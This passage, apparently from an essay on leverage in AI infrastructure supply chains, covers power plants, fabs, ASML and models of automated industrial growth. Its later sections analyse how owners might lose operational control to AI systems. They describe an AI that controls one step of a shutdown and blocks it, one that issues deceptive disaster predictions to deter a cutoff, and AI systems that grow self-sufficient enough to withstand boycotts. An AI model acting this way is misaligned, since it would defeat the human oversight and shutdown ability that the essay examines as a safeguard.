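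Few AI companies build their own power plants. Williams, a pipeline company, is building Meta's plants in Ohio, and Oracle has a 2.3-gigawatt deal with VoltaGrid, which installs and runs gas engines under long contracts. An off-grid data center in such a deal depends on a private monopoly instead of a regulated one, but the supplier also depends on the data center, because that plant has no other customer.

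### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

When xAI wanted to open its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 2024, a full grid connection would have taken years. The company instead began bringing in gas generators on trailers in June, and its first chips were running by early September. According to Thomas, this persuaded other companies that the method worked.

The generators were harder to run than xAI expected. When thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, their power use swings sharply. At Colossus it changed by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings and later connected the site to the grid.

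xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from Mississippi. xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, where an affiliate bought an old Duke Energy site in July 2025. This placed the plant under Mississippi's regulator, which told xAI that month that its turbines needed no air permit. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than a year. The number of turbines grew from 18 to 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines, the Mississippi Free Press reported.

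In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. The Justice Department, Mississippi's governor and a senior Pentagon official asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's attempt on October 19 and xAI's own on October 30, so the case continues. She found that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*).

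Fines alone might not make xAI stop running its unpermitted turbines. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if the court counted every turbine separately. Computers running on 495 megawatts of generators might rent for $8 million to $15 million a day. But Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by lawyers for the NAACP, says the NAACP also wants a court order to shut those turbines down. By avoiding the utility's queue, xAI gave its neighbors a chance to cut off part of its power supply, but only if they win before the permanent turbines are ready.

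### Designing chips in-house

A company that finds Nvidia's chips too expensive or too scarce can design its own. Google did this early, taking 15 months to design its first TPU and deploy it in its data centers in 2015. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in AI computing power mainly to its TPUs.

Nvidia has recently kept over 70% of its revenue after the direct costs of its products. A buyer that designs its own chips keeps some of that money, and the savings can be large, but it has to pay hundreds of engineers and write software that makes the chips useful. Designing chips therefore makes sense for a company that will install a million of them but not for one that needs a thousand.

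If every large buyer designed its own chips, Nvidia would lose most of its leverage but TSMC would lose none, because it makes Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. TSMC might gain leverage, since several smaller customers would have less bargaining power than one very large one. Google has also gained leverage over the AI developers that rent its TPUs, including Anthropic.

### How long a new fab takes

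A customer that wants to replace TSMC needs another company's leading-edge fab. Three projects in the United States show how long it can take to build one, even for experienced manufacturers.

| Fab | Announced | First target for production | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, Arizona (first fab) | May 2020 | 2024 | Volume production from late 2024 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2024 | No volume production by the start of 2026 |
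| Intel, Ohio (first fab) | January 2022 | 2025 | Postponed in 2025 to 2030 or 2031 |

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and took about three and a half years to get it working, whereas it has often built fabs in Taiwan in around two years. It had trouble finding skilled workers in Arizona and sent some from Taiwan. When the Arizona fab opened, TSMC's best fabs in Taiwan were already a generation ahead. EVXL's *Tesla and SpaceX Launch Terafab Chip Factory in Austin With No Timeline* (2026) puts the cost of TSMC's six Arizona fabs at $165 billion and forecasts that they won't make 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, until 2029.

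Samsung and Intel slowed construction of their new factories largely because they lacked customers for the added capacity, and Intel was also short of money. In July 2025 Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla in Taylor, Texas, which gave it a reason to finish the factory there. Buyers who want an alternative to TSMC can therefore speed up its construction by ordering chips in advance. Few do so, because a chip from a less reliable process costs more and may arrive late.

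### Musk's Terafab

Musk wants Tesla to build its own chip factory. He told Tesla's investors in January 2026 that the company needed one to remove a "probable constraint in three or four years," as Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026) reported. Tesla already buys chips from Samsung, TSMC and Micron, but Musk says they can't meet all its needs, according to Fortune (2026).

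The project, Terafab, now belongs to both SpaceX and Tesla. It is planned for Grimes County, Texas, and would make and package processors and memory in one building. Hong (2026), in *Everything's bigger in Texas*, reports a planned floor area of 100 million square feet, more than five times that of the largest building in the world today. Musk's target is a terawatt of computing power a year, which he estimates is 50 times what the world now produces.

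The funding announced so far falls short of these plans. A public notice in May put the cost at $55 billion or more, and at up to $119 billion with later phases, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026). In August Governor Abbott announced a first phase of $16.8 billion and a state grant of $30 million. The fab's future owners were already using the option to build elsewhere as leverage over Texas, warning in their applications for tax breaks that the project would probably move to another state, such as Arizona, without them.

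SpaceX can still withdraw cheaply. Ending its agreement with the county early would cost about $10 million today, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. That is less than 0.1% of the cost of the first phase. SpaceX warned in its May prospectus that Terafab "may not be successful," as Tom's Hardware noted, and Electrek (2026) found that the project had no binding terms at that point.

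Terafab's latest schedule calls for volume chip production in 2028, which Musk called "very aggressive," according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (October 21, 2026). The schedule looks hard to meet because Terafab plans to license Intel's 14A manufacturing process, which is not yet in production. As of the spring, Intel expected to begin trial production with 14A in 2028 and high-volume production in 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026). Musk would have to reach volume production a year before Intel planned to, in a new building with a new workforce.

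Tesla is also building a small research fab near Austin for about $3 billion, to make a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). Peddie, in *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab*, expects small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in late 2026 or early 2027. Production on this scale would help Tesla's engineers learn but do very little to replace TSMC.

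If Terafab works, Musk's companies will depend less on TSMC and more on Intel, for its manufacturing process, and ASML, for the machines that process requires. Even an unfinished Terafab could help them, because a credible plan to build a substitute can win better terms from existing suppliers, as happened with the Russian pipelines. TSMC has little reason to offer Musk such terms yet, since it has more orders than it can fill and knows he would lose little by abandoning the project.

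### China's attempt to replace ASML

China has the strongest motive to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, because it can't buy them. In early 2025 a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype that produces EUV light, according to a Reuters investigation that December. The machine had "not yet produced working chips," according to the investigation, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). More than 3,000 researchers work on the wider program, according to Tom's Hardware. The government aimed to make working chips with the machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

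EUV light is very difficult to produce, and a factory also needs extremely precise mirrors and a machine that can run day and night. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers started using the technology for mass production around 2019. China could get from research machines to mass production in less than 13 years, since it knows that the method works and has recruited former ASML engineers, but ASML keeps improving the machine that China would be copying.

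SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes advanced chips with older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. It prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. MERICS, a German research institute, estimated that SMIC lagged TSMC by roughly five years, based on SMIC's 7-nanometer chips. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found a further advance in a Huawei phone, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

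This method still leaves China dependent on foreign suppliers. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon dominate lithography, which CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls China's "most stubborn bottleneck." China's main lithography company, SMEE, has only about 4% of the world market even for the older type of machine in which it is strongest. But China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. As its stock of machines grows and its own equipment makers improve, a complete cutoff of older machines and spare parts would hurt China less each year.

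### How long replacement takes, and who gains

These cases suggest rough replacement times for a large, rich buyer that relies on today's engineers and construction workers. The times run from the decision to build to the start of useful production. The fab range comes from the American projects, and the EUV machine range is the most speculative.

| What the buyer replaces | Replacement time | Who gains leverage |
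| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid power, using generators on trailers | 4 months to 1 year | Generator makers, gas suppliers, regulators and courts |
| Grid power, using a permanent plant | 1 to 4 years | Pipeline owners, private power companies, regulators |
| Nvidia's chips, using its own designs | 2 to 3 years | TSMC and memory makers |
| TSMC, using another company's new fab | 4 to 9 years | ASML, and Intel or Samsung |
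| ASML's EUV machines | 10 years or more | The state that pays for the program |

The time needed to bring permanent power plants online varies mostly because of permits and pipelines. Crusoe ordered ten turbines for its Abilene site in December 2024 and had them all in place by January 2026. Project Jupiter filed its first permit applications in November 2025, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect it to reach full power before mid-2028.

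Replacing an electricity supplier usually gives a buyer more alternatives, because many companies sell turbines, engines and fuel cells. But in the chip industry, each replacement makes the buyer dependent on a company that is harder to replace than the last one.

The public can lose leverage even when competition increases. A private gas plant is subject to an air-quality regulator and the courts, but unlike with a utility, no state commission approves its prices and it has no duty to serve the public.

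## How fast could an automated economy build its own power plants and fabs?

In an AI-run economy, robots could build power plants and factories, including factories that make more robots. As the number of robots grew, they would replace existing plants and factories faster, and the current owners would lose their leverage sooner. Estimates of how fast such an economy could grow differ enormously, mainly because people disagree about whether machines can do all the work.

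### Counting what each industry needs

Binder's estimate is the most detailed. It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could switch to making arms. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017. One entry might give the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns.

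Today a shortage of workers limits how fast industry can expand, because new factories need staff. Binder removes this limit by treating robots and computers as products that the economy makes for itself, like trucks. He then asks how fast all industries together could grow if they reinvested everything they made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum growth rate.

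Suppose an economy has a single industry, which needs $1 of buildings and machines to produce $1 of output a year. Out of each dollar of output, 40 cents goes to materials and energy, and 10 cents replaces worn-out machines. The remaining 50 cents buys new machines, so capacity grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 years.

With hundreds of industries, each of these numbers becomes a table. Let x be the list of every industry's output. Table A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives its replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital it needs. If every industry grows at the same rate g and consumers get nothing,

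x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Only one growth rate solves this equation with a positive output for every industry, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. The solution also gives the mix of industries needed to grow at that rate. In Binder's results, machinery rises from 1.1% of US output to 17%, and construction from 4.7% to almost 20%.

In a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four workers because it works around the clock. He also assumes that an eight-chip AI server, with its share of the data center, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is very uncertain because it depends on how much computing power matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of 10,000.

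The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Years to double, machines used as much as today | Years to double, factories running around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
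| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Output therefore doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar doubling times, such as 1.0 year for France and 1.8 years for Germany. In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 when factories run around the clock, though he writes in his essay that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

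These figures assume that robots copy American production methods from 2017. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better use of existing or older methods would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. For example, robots don't need offices. When labor is cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can also be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Parts of this estimate are weak because the figures for how much cheaper builders could make each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support them.

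### Why electricity takes four years

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to a different mix, while keeping everyone's consumption at or above its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because the United States makes so little of either today. Electricity takes the longest because it is already a large industry and new power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce.

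If the economy invests half of its output and new plants take six months to build, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it invests 30% and plants take a year to build, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

On these figures, if power plant owners built nothing and newcomers built all the new plants, the owners' share of the power supply would fall to 50% after 4.3 years and to 25% after 6.6. A single data center can replace its electricity supplier much sooner, as xAI did with gas generators on trailers, but a whole economy can't get turbines sooner by outbidding other buyers.

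### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published a rougher estimate a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect physical industry to grow in three stages, taking off later than AI software and growing more slowly at first.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI systems direct them, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run companies, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines assemble products. Machines that small can be copied much faster, so their number might double in days or weeks.

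The robot stage matters most to the owners of power plants and fabs. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, by two methods, that self-reproducing robots could double in number in about a year with today's physical technology.

One way to estimate how fast an automated economy could double its factories is to compare their yearly output with their cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running the factories day and night under better management might cut that to one year. Another way is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six ordinary laborers would earn about $240,000 a year and repay its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to between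 one and two years because somebody would also have to build the robot factories, then shorten it again because AI would cut the cost of designing and managing the work.

They call their paper a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years." The paper's agreement with Binder's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting that they compare output with capital.

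### How leverage fades as a rival grows

A simple model turns these doubling times into a timetable for leverage. Suppose the existing owners, or incumbents, can supply 100 units of an input and a rival can supply one. If the rival's capacity doubles every T years and the incumbents build nothing, the rival reaches a fraction f of their capacity after

t = T × log₂(f / 0.01)

| Rival's capacity relative to incumbents' | Incumbents' controlled share | Years if rival doubles yearly | Years if rival doubles every two years | Years if rival doubles yearly after a five-year delay |
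| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 91% | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 50% | 6.6 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

The incumbents lose most of their leverage long before the rival matches their capacity. At an elasticity of 6, the price formula for a lost supplier implies that their refusal to supply a buyer would raise the buyer's price index by 152% at the start, 62% when the rival had a tenth of their capacity, and 15% when their capacities were equal.

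The last column is the better guide for fabs, which now take four to nine years to replace. During that delay, existing owners keep nearly all their leverage, however fast the rival might grow later.

Delays also slow the growth that follows. Binder shows this with an economy that would grow at a rate k if new plants started work at once. If each plant takes L years to build, the growth rate g satisfies

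g = k × e^(−gL)

With k = 0.8 a year, output doubles in 10 months if there is no construction delay, 1.4 years if plants take one year to build, and 2.9 years if they take five. Making the plants twice as productive would shorten the 2.9 years only to 2.2. A rival facing long construction times would therefore gain more from building plants faster than from making them more productive.

If the incumbents also double every year, they keep 99% of the supply indefinitely. If they double every two years while the rival doubles every year, the rival's supply relative to theirs doubles every two years, instead of every year as it would if they stood still. Incumbents start with working plants and customers, so they may well keep pace, but only by reinvesting about as much as the rival does. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start with equal output. One reinvests all of it and the other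 reinvests half, and after two years the first produces twice as much as the second.

Competition would discourage owners from sharing their gains. A company that paid large dividends, or a public fund that gave most of its income to citizens, would fall behind a competitor that spent all its income on new plants.

### The first robots have to come from somebody

A rival can't start from nothing. Its first robots need motors, chips and electricity, and existing companies sell all of them. Binder models this with a self-reproducing sector that receives a fraction s of GDP from the rest of the economy each year and reinvests everything it makes. If the sector grows at a rate g by itself and needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, it matches the size of the old economy after

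T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on structures, equipment and housing. If all of that went into the new sector, total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of GDP went into it, doubling would take about twelve years.

The owners of existing industry could therefore withhold more than 99% of the supplies and delay the new sector by only seven years. Each halving of the supplies delays it by no more than one doubling time. A boycott would only postpone the sector's growth unless every supplier took part. But a company that is the only source of an essential part can impose a complete boycott by itself.

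Refusing to sell equipment to the rival is much more effective early than late. Suppose the incumbents sell it enough each year to match its starting capacity. In the first year, those sales could double the rival's size. After five years of yearly doubling, the rival is 32 times as large and the same sales add only 3%. Ending the sales then might barely slow its growth, provided it could make everything it had been buying.

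Workers might also have a last period of strong leverage. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, and he thinks the boom could at first bring more people into factories. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, industry needs nearly everyone who can do manual work. A strike by electricians or machine-tool makers could then delay the robots meant to replace them. Unions that waited until the robots arrived would have much less bargaining power.

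Such an economy would need far more robots than exist now. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. He compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 million to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared.

### What industry averages hide

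Binder's tables are a good guide to steel, cement and ordinary machinery, which many companies know how to make, but a poor guide to advanced chips. He treats the United States as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that American factories could make everything the country now imports, including ASML's lithography machines. He also takes the amount of capital per dollar of output from broader statistics that divide the economy into only about 70 industries, so he treats a leading-edge fab as if it needed no more equipment for its output than an average plant in its group.

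A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck, because extra spending may not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry could make up for long lead times. He added that he had not studied this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden in a larger sector.

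Chips are a small share of capital, so a high price would do little harm, as with gallium, but an economy that could get no chips at all would stop adding robots. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder himself says chips and robots could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects ASML's machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2030. According to a summary of his interview in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), the machines could cap AI computing at 200 gigawatts a year. That is still a lot of computing, but the cap would give ASML leverage over everyone who wanted more.

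An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States gives the most pessimistic forecast, in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Even with capable humanoid robots and AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer expects advanced chip capacity to grow only about 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of just over five.

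The engineer's main reason is that chipmakers have to learn by experiment. Making a chip takes thousands of steps, and a change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Nobody can simulate all of these interactions, so engineers run real wafers, look for faults, adjust the machines and try again. Leading-edge fabs have historically taken one or two years to get enough working chips this way. A rival that bought the same machines would still have to repeat many of the experiments.

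AI could analyze each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers. Binder puts a production run at about 90 days and assumes that AI could cut most production times by two thirds. Six consecutive rounds of experiments would then take six months instead of 18. He also counts the time a new fab needs to raise its share of working chips as a limit that AI can't remove.

The forecast deserves little weight. The engineer calls it a guess, used Claude heavily in writing the piece, and gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another. The account of how fabs improve with experience is more convincing, and the engineer does this work.

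Another commenter suggested that robots could use older chips, which don't require EUV machines to make. This would help a rival whose robots needed only simple control chips. A rival whose robots relied on large AI models would need more chips and electricity for the same work, and might fall behind competitors with the best chips.

### Do the robots work?

Binder's growth rates apply only once robots can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. In August 2026 he described robots that could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Unitree, a Chinese company, was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hoped to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder argues that the remaining obstacle has been the lack of a cheap substitute for the human operator, rather than the machinery. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the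 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled work under skilled control.

That argument is reasonable for a single task in front of a camera. But building a power plant involves thousands of different tasks in changing weather, and a robot that succeeds 99% of the time could still do a lot of damage. According to the Samsung engineer, humanoid robots would add little in advanced fabs because purpose-built machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs.

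Many economists doubt that growth will speed up nearly this much. Jones and Tonetti expect weak links, such as tasks that machines do badly, to hold back growth. They estimate that output might be only 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might not be noticeable until after 2100. Coey (2026) replies in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that they rely on data from the past forty years or so, when nothing like today's AI existed. He adds that companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks machines do badly.

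Binder also responds to the weak links argument. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labor. This works for tasks that most people can learn, but it doesn't help with a missing EUV machine, which even a million workers without specialist skills could not build.

Vasco Grilo made a broader criticism when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that a forecast of slow growth may be correct if it is based on the belief that full automation won't happen. People also disagree about how much widespread automation would speed up growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*,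 a 2023 debate, Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI does most tasks, while Matt Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

The evidence supports fast growth in power plants, steel mills and simple factories if general-purpose robots arrive, but it is much weaker for fast growth in leading-edge chip production. The owners of ordinary plants should therefore expect to lose their leverage first, and ASML and TSMC could keep theirs for years longer.

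### What robots can't make more of

Even a fully automated economy would need some things that factories can't produce. Their owners could gain leverage as everything else became cheap.

Minerals are the least serious constraint on average. Mining accounts for about 1% of output, so higher mining costs would slow growth only slightly. But some minerals would become much harder to get. Binder estimates that if the economy grew tenfold, miners would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of iron, 3.3 times as much for copper and 7 times as much for dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps magnets working at high temperatures. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. Dysprosium has poorer substitutes and comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, so whoever controls those deposits might keep considerable leverage.

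Oil would run out first, since by Binder's estimate too little is left to build an economy five times the present size with today's methods. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. Binder agrees with a commenter that four hours of storage is too little, so growth with a reliable solar grid would probably be slower.

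With better technology, the energy supply could grow much faster. Binder designs a solar grid out of very thin panels that last only a year. Even counting the factories that make it, the grid could double in two or three weeks. The design needs types of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and he leaves open whether robots and chips could grow as fast.

Growth at anything like this speed would soon run into a shortage of land. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, and Binder's solar grid would produce about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth. That is 8.4 doublings, so at one doubling a year, the solar panels would need every field, forest and city within nine years. Long before then, landowners would hold a scarce resource that robots couldn't make, unless builders moved to the oceans or into space. These landowners would include ordinary homeowners,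 if governments still protected their property.

Permits are scarce only because governments limit them, and Binder's faster estimates assume that officials cause no delay. This removes one of the main obstacles American developers faced in 2026. He argues that a ban in one place would push builders elsewhere, and that some country would always accept them because the profits would be so large. That is probably true of steel mills and solar farms, but less true of leading-edge fabs while they need ASML's machines, because the Dutch government can block their export to such a country.

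A rival also needs protection from seizure and attack, especially if its new plants threaten powerful incumbents. It would usually have to get this from a state, which could demand a share of the output or a say in how the plants run. Fast growth would make the leading states harder to resist. As Binder notes, a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, including of weapons. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow all the others. A country with a quarter of the world's industry would match the rest combined in about 1.6 years if its industry doubled every year and theirs didn't grow.

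### Whom the new plants serve

Fast construction helps the existing owners if AI systems work for them. The owners can use their own robots to expand and keep their share, and they will depend less on suppliers and workers who might have refused to deal with them. Most people would gain no leverage from this, however many plants were built.

If AI systems work for a rival company or state, the new plants shift leverage to that rival. If the rival sold chips, TSMC's customers would benefit from having a second supplier. But if it kept all its chips, it would no longer depend on TSMC, while TSMC's other customers would be as dependent as before.

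If no human directs the new plants, people lose one way to stop them each time the plants start making another input they need. Self-sufficiency therefore matters more than size. AI systems with a tenth of the world's industry could withstand a boycott if they made every part they needed, whereas systems with half of it could still be vulnerable if they had to buy one kind of chip from a factory that people controlled. The factory's owners could not stop the existing machines overnight, but they could prevent the AI systems from building more until the systems could make the chip themselves.

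## Do owners keep control when AI systems run the plants?

The owners of a chip factory can hold back AI systems only if the factory's machines do what the owners want, and legal title doesn't guarantee this. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) divides operational control into the abilities to observe a system, make decisions about it, check those decisions and carry them out. The paper is mainly about regions and countries, but a company that owns a power plant needs the same abilities to control it.

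Owners can lose operational control while keeping every legal right. In 2022 a Polish regional railway sent trains to an independent workshop for maintenance, and several wouldn't start afterwards. Security researchers working for the workshop reported that the trains' software contained code to lock a train that had stood for days at a competitor's workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, denied writing the code and sued the researchers. The railway owned these trains throughout but couldn't run them until the researchers found a way to unlock them.

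### From a suspicion to a shutdown

Suppose the owner of a power plant suspects that a customer's AI systems are doing something dangerous and wants to cut off power to the customer's data center. The owner has to notice the danger, understand what the cutoff would do and give the order. A person or a machine then has to carry out the order, and courts or police may have to back it. If each of these five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the cutoff would succeed only 59% of the time. An AI system that controlled any one of the steps could block the cutoff.

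Even noticing a problem often depends on software. On August 14, 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and for more than an hour the control room staff didn't realize it had failed or that their grid was in trouble. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI tool from a US national laboratory that helps control room staff with alarms. A tool like this might have helped FirstEnergy, but if the staff came to see only the alarms the AI selected, they wouldn't know about the ones it left out.

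The owner would need to know whether the shutdown would also black out a hospital or overload a neighboring line. Cruzes recommends testing such decisions on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the infrastructure, and using language models to explain how the system is behaving. This could make owners much better informed, but they would have no independent check if one AI system ran the plant, the simulation and the explanations. If that system predicted a disaster whenever someone proposed a shutdown, the owner could not easily tell whether the prediction was deceptive.

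People will probably keep the right to give the order for longer than the other steps, because the law assigns it to a company's directors and officers. But the right could become a formality. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still officially make the decisions but look to AI systems for advice on what laws to pass and even on what the law is. A company's directors could end up in the same position.

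An owner's order also has to reach the equipment. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to some 225,000 customers. Staff at one company watched the cursor move on a screen they could no longer control. The distributors restored power within about six hours by sending crews to close the breakers by hand. This worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

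In October 2021, Facebook had trouble getting back into its own data centers, even though nobody was trying to keep it out. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the data centers from one another and from the internet, which disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix the fault. The engineers had to go to the buildings, where security measures designed to stop intruders also slowed them down. Facebook's services were down for about six hours.

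If someone tries to keep the owner out, the owner will need a court order and people to enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of the work of police, armies and courts, which now depend on people who can refuse orders. Police robots that never refuse orders might suit an owner, but not if they run on the AI systems that the owner is trying to shut down.

### What runs without people in 2026

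NLR, the laboratory where Choi works, points out that many parts of the electricity grid already respond to disruptions without people immediately stepping in. Protective devices cut off a line when the current surges, far faster than a person could react. They mostly follow fixed rules that engineers can inspect. Grid operators also use newer AI systems, mainly for advice.

The California ISO, a nonprofit that directs power over lines mostly owned by utilities, uses AI agents to review requests to take power plants and lines out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes the system, which Khuhro's company, OATI, built. The grid operator receives more than 700 new requests a day from across much of the western United States. Reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. Every night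 the agents analyze more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, about a second each.

Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. But checking everything from scratch would take a reviewer the 40 hours again. The reviewers' control depends on how often they look closely enough to disagree, and Khuhro doesn't report how often they do.

Power plants have used automatic controls for decades, and vendors now offer AI agents on top of them. Emerson's *Ovation AI Agents* describes software that monitors a plant, diagnoses faults and guides the staff's response while "keeping operators firmly in control." Amazon Web Services (2026) calls its agent for grid control rooms a "co-operator" that makes recommendations, with a human in the lead. Both companies want to sell to cautious customers, so their descriptions are good evidence that customers insist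 on human control but weaker evidence that tired operators on night shifts exercise it.

Software has more freedom in data centers. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centers, within limits its engineers had set. Ordinary software also assigns work to machines and moves that work to other machines when one fails. But people still have to step in when the automation breaks. In October 2025, two automated programs in Amazon's cloud interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers restored the address by hand, and some services were unreliable for about 15 hours.

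In a leading chip factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers, and software decides which machine processes them next. People mainly maintain the machines, investigate faults and improve the process. An equipment supplier may also be able to stop production. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

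| Facility | What runs automatically | Who can physically stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power plant | Output control and emergency shutdown | Plant operators, fuel suppliers |
| Grid | Isolation of faults | Control room staff, crews at substations |
| Data center | Assignment of computing work, some cooling | Technicians on site, the power company |
| Chip factory | Wafer transport and scheduling | Engineers on site, power and gas suppliers, reportedly ASML for EUV machines |

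In 2026, people can therefore still disconnect every kind of plant in the chain, whether or not governments have the legal power to order it. Owners have never fully controlled who can switch off their plants, and foreign states may be able to do it by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country could sabotage a rival's AI project fairly easily, through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centers.

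### Coal miners who could stop a country

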